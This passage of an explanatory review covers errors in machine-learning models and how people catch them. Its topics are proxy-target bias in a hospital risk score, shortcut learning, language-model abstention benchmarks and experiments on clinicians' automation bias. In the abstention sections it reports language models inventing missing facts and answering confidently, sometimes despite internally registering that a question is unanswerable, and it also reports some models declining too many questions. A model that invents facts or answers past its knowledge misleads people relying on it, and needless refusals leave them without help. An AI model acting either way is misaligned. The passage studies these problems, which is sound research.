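The study's best-known figure is larger but comes from a simulation, in which the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, based on how ill they turned out to be. That information isn't available in advance, so the 26.7% is probably a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

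The doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant in the study's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within the same score bands would have given 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected who joined, so the doctors' judgement isn't the only possible reason for the small correction.

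The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Giving a model more information can make it worse if it was trained on a stand-in for the outcome of interest. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the example of arrests as a stand-in for crimes. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. A model given the neighbourhood will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, but its prediction will be a less accurate forecast of crime than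 one made without that information.

They prove a general version of this. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the stand-in used as the target, $X$ the inputs the model already has and $Z$ a new one. If, among cases with the same $X$, $Z$ tends to rise with $Y'$ but fall with $Y$, then adding $Z$ improves predictions of $Y'$ and worsens predictions of $Y$. (The proof assumes that the prediction changes in a straight line with $Z$.)

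They then trained two models to predict costs on a synthetic version of the hospital data. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the model with 128 inputs identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

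A shortcut is a clue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not when the model is used. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous, so ink tended to appear with that diagnosis in the training images. But the model is supposed to help doctors make that judgement, before anyone has drawn on the skin.

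A small invented example shows why a test can miss this. Let $a$ be 1 if a lesion looks cancerous and 0 if it doesn't, and let $k$ be 1 if there is ink around it and 0 if there isn't. A model calls the lesion cancerous when this score is above 0.5:

$$s=w\,a+(1-w)\,k$$

If doctors inked exactly the lesions that look cancerous, $a$ and $k$ are equal in every training and test image. The score then equals $a$ for any $w$, so every version of the model gets the same test result. On images without ink, the score is $w\,a$. A model with $w=0.9$ still detects every cancerous-looking lesion, while one with $w=0.3$ detects none.

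D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut carries information missing from the other inputs. For example, if a doctor's ink marks also reflected a biopsy result that the rest of the image doesn't show, the model with the best test score would have to use the ink.

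When a training procedure is underspecified, chance can determine which model it produces. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

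A medical model that detects diabetic eye disease showed a similar effect. Ten copies varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, even allowing for the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712). Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital that retrains its model therefore can't assume that an earlier audit still applies, even if the test score hasn't changed. The new version may also make different mistakes from those staff have learned to expect.

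An average can also hide a group of people the model serves badly. If a model is 97% accurate for 95% of patients and 57% accurate for the rest, its overall accuracy is 95%. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies of a skin-condition classifier by their accuracy on different skin types. On one skin type, with 798 test images, accuracy varied between copies more than chance would easily explain. The evidence is exploratory. Another skin type had only 109 images, too few for a reliable estimate, and the groups with the least training data are often the hardest to test as well.

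### Questions a language model should decline

A language model may never have learned a fact, or may have learned one that has since changed. If it declines to answer, the person knows to look elsewhere. Ordinary tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer were penalized one point, it would lose 0.6 points on average.

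*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. One question asked how much of a drug to give a dog and stated the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rested on a false premise or had answers that changed after the model's training. On one medical dataset, the models almost never declined to answer. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. Models with this training often invented the missing information, sometimes after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

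For questions with outdated answers, the more accurate models tended to abstain less. This makes sense, because a model that has learned the old answer well has no sign that the answer has changed. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the program that judged the models' answers was only 88% accurate, so small differences mean little. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem can't be solved but still fail to abstain. If so, part of the problem is a tendency to answer, which training could change.

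More recent measurements come from a test of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, told each model to answer only if confident and gave it no search tools. With $c$ correct answers, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, the score is

$$100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get fully right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and earlier editions of its leaderboard continue the test into 2026. The table shows the most accurate model in each edition (GPT-5 tied with Grok 4). Its wrong-answer figures for 2026 are calculated from accuracy and score.

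| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of misses that were wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, harder questions) | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Leaving out partly correct answers, 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong, compared with 13% of Fable 5.2's. When Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Error rates in everyday use should be lower, because the designers chose questions that leading models find difficult.

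A model can decline too many questions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models matched the reference descriptions equally often (38.8%), but Llama-3.1-8B gave false answers to 30% of questions and Gemma-2-9B to 59%, because Llama declined more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. A person has to answer each question a model declines, so the best refusal rate depends on how quickly that person can find the answer and how much harm a false answer would do.

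### Ways of finding unknown errors

Random checks are a slow way to find confident errors. If a model is confidently wrong in one case out of 500, a checker will look at 500 cases on average to find one error. A team can instead pay people for each case they find where the model is confidently wrong. A lung specialist might enter the same pneumonia patient's data with and without asthma and notice the model's error within minutes.

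These searches don't measure how common an error is, because the searchers choose the cases. They also miss errors the searchers can't recognise. A doctor shown one patient's score from the cost-based model would have little reason to call it wrong, since the bias appeared only when researchers compared thousands of patients who had the same score.

Another approach is to train a model that people can read. Caruana and colleagues did this with records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the original project. Their model calculates the risk of death, $r$, from a sum:

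$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one fact, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ shows the joint effect of two facts. A doctor can look at every curve and flatten or redraw any that make no sense. Readability did not reduce accuracy here, as the model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the best of the less readable methods in the comparison.

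The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe the 1990s neural network had learned the chest-pain pattern as well. Nobody knew, because the readable rules of the time didn't include chest pain. The curves also showed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the code for "normal or not measured".

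This method depends on an expert noticing something odd, so a false pattern that looks plausible will pass. The curves of a model that predicts cost would probably look sensible, because sicker people do cost more. Large models are also hard to check. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted hospital readmissions, had more than 4,000 terms, and instead of reading them all, they showed the six most important terms for each of three patients. Images and free text are even harder to check, since no single pixel has a curve that a doctor could judge.

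Subgroup tests don't require a readable model. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test: comparing accuracy across groups, testing on data from a changed setting (such as a new camera), and altering one input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Gourabathina and colleagues used the third kind when they reworded patient messages in their studies.

A subgroup test needs both the right groups and the right measure. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied appeared unbiased when its cost predictions were compared by race, but comparing health by race revealed the bias. The measure may be needed for only a sample of people. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of three possible targets. But someone has to think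 of a better target before a method can select it. Teams can also overlook groups. The designers of the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Some methods look for the groups automatically. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, starts with an ordinary model, which has probably learned any easy shortcut, and uses it to split the training data into parts where the shortcut works differently. The method improved accuracy for the worst-served group in spotting toxic comments, without needing group labels. In a test on coloured digits, it failed when colour was a weaker clue than shape, because the ordinary model was then less likely to rely on colour.

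Finally, a team can record when people overrule the model and train a second model to predict when they will. This takes little extra work because people already make these corrections, and it can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. But it only finds errors that people already catch. In the invented example of 100 X-rays, the radiologist rejected three of the model's ten wrong answers and five of its right ones. A second model trained on those eight rejections would learn from more false alarms than real errors, and it would treat the other seven errors as correct answers. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the doctors' choices barely differed from the cost-based ranking, so a model trained on them would have learned almost nothing about the bias.

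### Whether larger and broader models close the gaps

Larger models trained on broader data might make much of this unnecessary. The evidence for this is strong for missing facts. The most accurate model's share of wrong answers fell from 49% to 12% in about a year, even though the later questions were harder. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4's lead in accuracy at the time might have come from its reported size of 3 trillion parameters. Search tools can supply many of the facts that models still lack, though Jackson and colleagues warn that a poorly calibrated model may not search when it needs to.

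Size matters much less for whether a model declines to answer when it should. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in abstention between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. On the current leaderboard, versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests under 2 billion parameters, comes close with 8%. Developers can evidently train a model of almost any size to decline, although a small one will have less knowledge to draw on when it does answer.

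D'Amour and colleagues also found that a larger model, first trained on 300 million images, classified unusual images more accurately than their standard classifier. Accuracy rose from 20% to 56% on heavily pixelated photographs and from 26% to 52% on familiar objects in unusual settings. But accuracy still varied by chance between copies of the larger model, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs. Both classifiers are now old, but among the newer models that Saxena and colleagues tested, the larger ones were not reliably more robust.

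A wrong target is a different kind of problem, because a better model predicts the wrong thing more accurately. The extra inputs had this effect in the experiment by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. Broader training data may help when a variable is missing. A language model trained on medical textbooks has information about the danger of asthma that the pneumonia models lacked, and it might flag the rule if someone asked it to review it. But if a hospital trained the same language model further on its own pneumonia records, the training would again favour a prediction of 5%.

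## Experiments on people who receive wrong output from a model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how well physicians who know the technology catch a language model's mistakes. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who saw no planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

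According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the score included points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The group without planted errors got the leading diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the group with them.

These averages include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the whole 14-point loss came from the other three cases, the loss on those averaged about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice may have been closer to 40 points.

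But both groups received advice, so the trial can't show how the physicians would have done with none. Part of the gap could be due to right advice helping instead of wrong advice hurting. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) included a group without a model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians in that trial judged up to six cases each, and the median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without, a difference that chance could explain. If right advice helped Qazi's physicians as little as that, wrong advice caused most of the 14-point gap. But the two trials used different physicians and cases, so this is only suggestive.

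In Goh's trial, the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it. Physicians who had the model under-relied on it and missed most of that advantage, while Qazi's physicians over-relied on a model. A campaign to make doctors more sceptical of models in general would help only with over-reliance.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured the harm of wrong advice in an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, who judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure (The Hospitalist). They saw two of the cases without a model to set a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023). A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline, and a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (Patient Safety Learning, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized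 patients*, 2023).

A biased model of this kind has an incomplete-knowledge flaw, and such flaws often affect only some patients. If a model is biased for one group and sound for everyone else, Jabbour's figures imply that its advice lowers overall accuracy only when that group makes up more than about 28% of cases. If the group is smaller, its patients would get worse diagnoses while the hospital's average accuracy improved. The explanations did not prevent the harm, even though they showed that the model was using irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

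### Experience and attention in radiology

Experienced readers resist wrong advice better, but how much better is uncertain. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all right, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

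| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This experiment also compares wrong advice with right advice. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not measure how the radiologists performed without suggestions. Still, a radiologist who ignored the suggestions would not have dropped from about 80% to 20% unless the 12 mammograms were far harder than the others.

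*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment that includes the missing comparison. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with a model's markings and once without. On scans where the model raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings normal without the model and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The most experienced readers seemed unaffected, whereas in the mammography experiment they lost 37 points. With so few readers at each level, the aneurysm result can't rule out a modest effect on experts. A false alarm may also be easier to dismiss than a wrong rating of the whole image, because it gives the reader something specific to look at.

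A model that fails to flag something can be more harmful, because it changes where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the model failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This is automation bias in the strict sense, because radiologists who had checked as usual and been misled would have looked for just as long.

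The finding matters wherever staff act on an alarm from either the person or the model. In the earlier laboratory example, the person alone missed 20% of hazards and the pair missed 6%. If the person's detection rate dropped when the model raised no alarm, by the same proportion as these radiologists' did, the pair would miss about 17% and lose most of the benefit of adding the model.

Endoscopists did better in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (2022), where they judged 504 clips of bowel lesions with advice from a real model that made its own mistakes. Right advice raised the odds that they gave the advised answer by a factor of 3.48, and wrong advice by a factor of 1.85. An error planted by experimenters can contradict a clear image, whereas a model's own errors may fall on cases that already look doubtful to a specialist. Specialists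 would then find it easier to treat those errors with caution, but harder to correct them.

### Whether people notice unfamiliar cases

A model often gets worse when the cases differ from those it learned from, and people could be a safeguard if they noticed. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving people three tasks: predicting whether a defendant released before trial would break the terms of release, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and guessing which of five professions a short online biography described. The models had learned only from defendants older than about 25 and from biographies of at least 281 characters, so younger defendants and shorter biographies served as the unfamiliar cases.

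Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online, who judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. They were split into six equal groups. One group never saw the model's work, two saw it only during a short training phase, and three also saw its predictions while they decided. The table shows accuracy when people and models worked separately.

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
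|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, people who had the model's help did worse than the model alone in every task and every group. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases. Assisted people roughly matched the model in the two tasks about defendants, and a few groups did slightly better, but never by more than chance could explain. Assisted people still did worse than the model at guessing professions.

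Judging by the table, most of that narrowing came from the model getting worse. On pretrial violations, the model lost 13.4 points and people working alone lost 5.0. Liu and colleagues chose the age and length limits to make the model's drop as large as possible, then drew five random samples and used the one with the largest drop. This is a sensible way to create a clear contrast, but another split of the same data would probably show less narrowing.

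In the pretrial task, people agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seemed to recognise that the model was less reliable for young defendants. But the same drop appeared in the group that never saw a prediction, where "agreeing" only means happening to give the same answer. So the drop can arise just because people and the model make fewer of the same mistakes about young defendants. In the reoffending task, the drop was significant in three groups, two of which never saw predictions.

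Another reason to doubt that people spotted the shift is that, in the pretrial task, every group that had seen the model at work also agreed less often with its *right* predictions for young defendants, so any added suspicion was not limited to wrong predictions. On familiar defendants, people in these two tasks mostly agreed with wrong predictions at least as often as with right ones, so their agreement was not a useful sign of whether the model was correct.

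The pattern was different for professions. People who saw the model's predictions agreed with its errors at least as often on short biographies as on long ones, and they usually agreed with its correct answers more often. Liu and colleagues think people felt less sure of themselves with so little text and turned to the model. If so, they relied on it more where it was weaker, and their doubts were misplaced, since people working alone were more accurate on the short biographies.

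The experiment gives little support to the idea that people sense when a model is judging a case unlike those it was trained on. Participants had few ways to tell. They could see a defendant's age, but they could recognize it as a warning only if they knew that the training data included no one that young.

### Reactions to errors that people have seen

People who watch a model fail rely on it less, though perhaps not by enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price and sold them the chance if their bid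 was at least that high, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People bid $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because a tool that can draw hard diagrams but not simple ones is difficult to predict.

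A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to $0.45 per attempt here, and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25. The value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by six cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and some may have doubted their own skill. Even if this doubt explains the low bids after one failure, and the same doubt applied to everyone, bids should still have fallen by 12 cents.

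If a model's error rate suddenly jumped from 10% to 50%, people would need to sharply change how they treat it. These participants made only a slight change, even though they saw every failure reported on screen. Qazi's physicians got no such notice. The bids are limited evidence, because they measure willingness to use a tool, not the ability to spot its mistakes.

People can also cause wrong output by leaving out information the model needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Three language models that received the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever source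 they liked. Many participants gave the chatbot only some of the details, and some left the right condition out of their answer even when the chatbot mentioned it. The participants were acting out a scenario, and real patients know more about their own symptoms. Even so, a test that gives a model all the facts is a poor guide to how well it will do when a member of the public supplies them.

### When a better model makes a worse team

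People who use a model for a long time may learn where it fails, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who uses a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, and she accepts wrong predictions that the old model would not have made.

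In an experiment run as an online game, workers judged 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from a model called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. A "compute" button gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting every answer would earn nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

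Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. In one group, Marvin now failed only on some of the objects it used to get wrong, such as *small* blue squares. In another group, it began to fail on objects it used to get right. The first group earned more than workers whose Marvin never changed. The second group earned less, because they had to unlearn the old pattern of errors and find the new one.

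An update that makes the model more accurate can still cost a worker most of her pay. If she has fully learned the old pattern, she accepts 80 of every 100 objects, all correctly, and earns $3.20. After a compatible update, she still earns $3.20 with the same habit, or $3.40 if she learns the new pattern. If instead all 15 of the new errors fall among the 80 objects she accepts, she gets 65 right and 15 wrong, and earns $0.20. In the joint error rate, the model's accuracy $a$ has gone up, but $w$, the share of its wrong answers that she accepts, has risen from 0 to 1. This is the worst case, with a heavy penalty for errors, and she would presumably notice before long because the game showed her the result of each choice. A doctor who learns weeks later whether a patient was readmitted would take longer to notice.

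Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score for the new version $h_2$ of a model $h_1$:

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

A score of 1 means the update added no new errors. The researchers trained models on 200 records and then on 5,000 for three tasks: predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The larger training set improved every model's AUROC, but the updates scored only 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old version had got right. A gain in AUROC doesn't guarantee more right answers to yes-or-no questions, which may partly explain the low scores. The jump from 200 records to 5,000 is also bigger than most updates in practice.

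Developers can raise the compatibility score by training the new version to minimise $L_c=L+\lambda D$, where $L$ is the ordinary loss, $D$ is the same loss counted only on cases the old version got right, and $\lambda$ sets how much the new errors matter. In these tests, a moderate $\lambda$ improved compatibility considerably with little loss of accuracy, but nearly full compatibility reduced accuracy much more.

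Even retraining on identical data creates new errors. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, trained 25 pairs of simple credit-risk models that differed only in their random seeds. The average accuracy was 70.5%, but the second model in a pair got 5.5% of the first one's right answers wrong. (Another of their measures implies about two-thirds more new errors than that, so the exact size is uncertain.)

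Contaminated data makes this worse. Srivastava and colleagues also added noisy records to training sets, as a team might do by collecting labels from social media, and compatibility often fell significantly even when accuracy rose. The new errors were concentrated where the noise was. If a hospital adds a large archive in which one finding is often mislabelled, the updated model may score better overall but start missing that finding. The radiologists with the most experience of the old version would have the least reason to check for it.

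### What reviews find, and what short experiments miss

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that accuracy in one task can be compared with quality in another. On average, people with a model did better than people alone ($g=0.64$) but worse than either people or the model alone, whichever was better ($g=-0.23$).

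Whether pairing people with a model helped depended heavily on which was better alone. When people beat the model, the pair usually beat both ($g=0.46$), but when the model beat the people, the pair did worse than the model ($g=-0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design and a 73% accurate model for different tasks. In sorting bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and pairs 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and pairs 69%, four points below the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment.

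The review does not show that a fault which drags a model below human level will turn a pair that loses by working together into one that gains, because it compares different tasks and teams, not the same team before and after a fault. People who are used to a strong model would at first keep treating it as strong, and the Marvin game shows the harm this does. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2023, so more pairs today probably fall into the group where the model is better alone and the person's changes do net harm. Results looked better for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, than for decisions ($g=0.19$ against $-0.27$), though the gain on creative tasks could be chance.

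These averages may not fully apply to people with more practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, published in September 2026) reanalyses the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's review. The typical study lasted one session, with a median of 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers gave that feedback in any condition. In those conditions, the pair's result relative to its better member averaged $g=0.12$, compared with $-0.17$ in the others. This is weak evidence that feedback helps, because the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero and no study varied feedback while holding everything else constant. But the description of the studies is solid, and it shows that most of this literature covers people who are new to the model they work with.

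Feedback helps people only if they can learn something from it. In three studies that showed participants the result of each case, Berger and colleagues found that they came to follow a better model more closely over time only when there were informative signals about when it was right. A radiologist may wait months to find out whether a shadow was cancer, and may never learn the outcome for patients who went elsewhere.

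The results of these experiments also need careful interpretation because the error rates were high. Qazi's physicians received wrong output in half of their cases, and Dratsch's radiologists in 30% of those after the first ten. In the loan experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, the advice was wrong in 4 of 12 cases. Researchers have a good reason to use such high rates. If a model erred once in 100 mammograms, each radiologist would have to read 1,200 of them to encounter 12 errors, the number Dratsch and colleagues included in 40. Choosing the errors also lets researchers give the same case to one person with good advice and to another with bad advice, so any difference in their answers must come from the advice and not from the difficulty of the case.

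Overall accuracy in such an experiment means little outside it, because it depends on the share of suggestions that are bad. In Dratsch's experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right on 79.7% of mammograms with good suggestions and 19.8% with bad ones, which averages to about 62% when 30% of the suggestions are bad. If only 2% were bad, the same two rates would average to 78.5%, and the total would barely show the harm.

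The two rates might also change. Someone who meets an error in every third case has reason to be suspicious, but may stop looking after a month without one, so experiments with many errors could make people seem better at catching them than they are at work. On the other hand, people given a written case can't examine the patient again or ask a colleague, and nobody suffers if they answer wrongly, which could make them seem worse at it. A 75-minute session can't show which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies between workplaces.

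## Experiments on ways to help people catch a model's errors

A remedy for over-reliance has to lower $w$, the share of wrong answers that people accept. It must not raise $o$, the share of right answers that they reject, so much that the gain disappears. Overall accuracy is a poor test of such a remedy because it can rise when people accept more right answers, even if they catch no more wrong ones.

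### Explanations

If a model gives its reasons, a person can check the reasoning instead of comparing the answer with a hunch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a model. The other groups saw GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in a diagnosis.

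Radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without a model, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain answer. Part of the 7.2 points may have come from better advice, because the model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it answered plainly. Each case counts for 5 percentage points, so the extra correct answer could account for up to 5 points of the difference. After adjustment for the radiologists' backgrounds, the advantage over the plain answer was no longer statistically significant.

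Testing whether explanations help people catch errors requires separate results for right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could explain. Explanations therefore lowered $o$, the share of right advice that people overrode, but left $w$, the share of wrong advice that they followed, at about 60%.

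*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations written by a language model made people rely on its predictions more but didn't make their decisions more accurate. With persuasive explanations, people also took longer to decide, and fewer of them were more accurate than the model. One likely reason is that a language model can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one. Explanations also failed to protect clinicians from the biased model in Jabbour's experiment.

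### Confidence signals and accuracy reminders

A warning can be more useful than an explanation if it appears mainly beside wrong answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained to use AI. Each physician judged six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

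The design combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, shown above each recommendation, with a traffic light specific to the case. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

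Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In an earlier trial by the same research group, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points, so the signals may have recovered about half of a loss of that size. But the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and a gain at the low end of the interval would recover only a tenth of the loss. The gain is also averaged over all six cases, so some of it could have come from physicians trusting the three sound recommendations more.

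The planted errors probably made the traffic light look better than it would in ordinary use. A model that can diagnose a case correctly will easily detect a planted wrong diagnosis. In a hospital, the wrong answers would be ChatGPT's own, and GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, would be prone to the same mistakes. The other two raters would make some of them too, since language models' errors tend to overlap.

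### Descriptions of where the model fails

Developers can tell people which kinds of case the model gets wrong, instead of rating each answer. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Each person judged 30 items with the help of a simulated model. The model was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten items from two difficult groups, such as two similar kinds of woodpecker. Some participants saw a short notice beside each difficult item, for example that the model was 20% accurate on items of that type.

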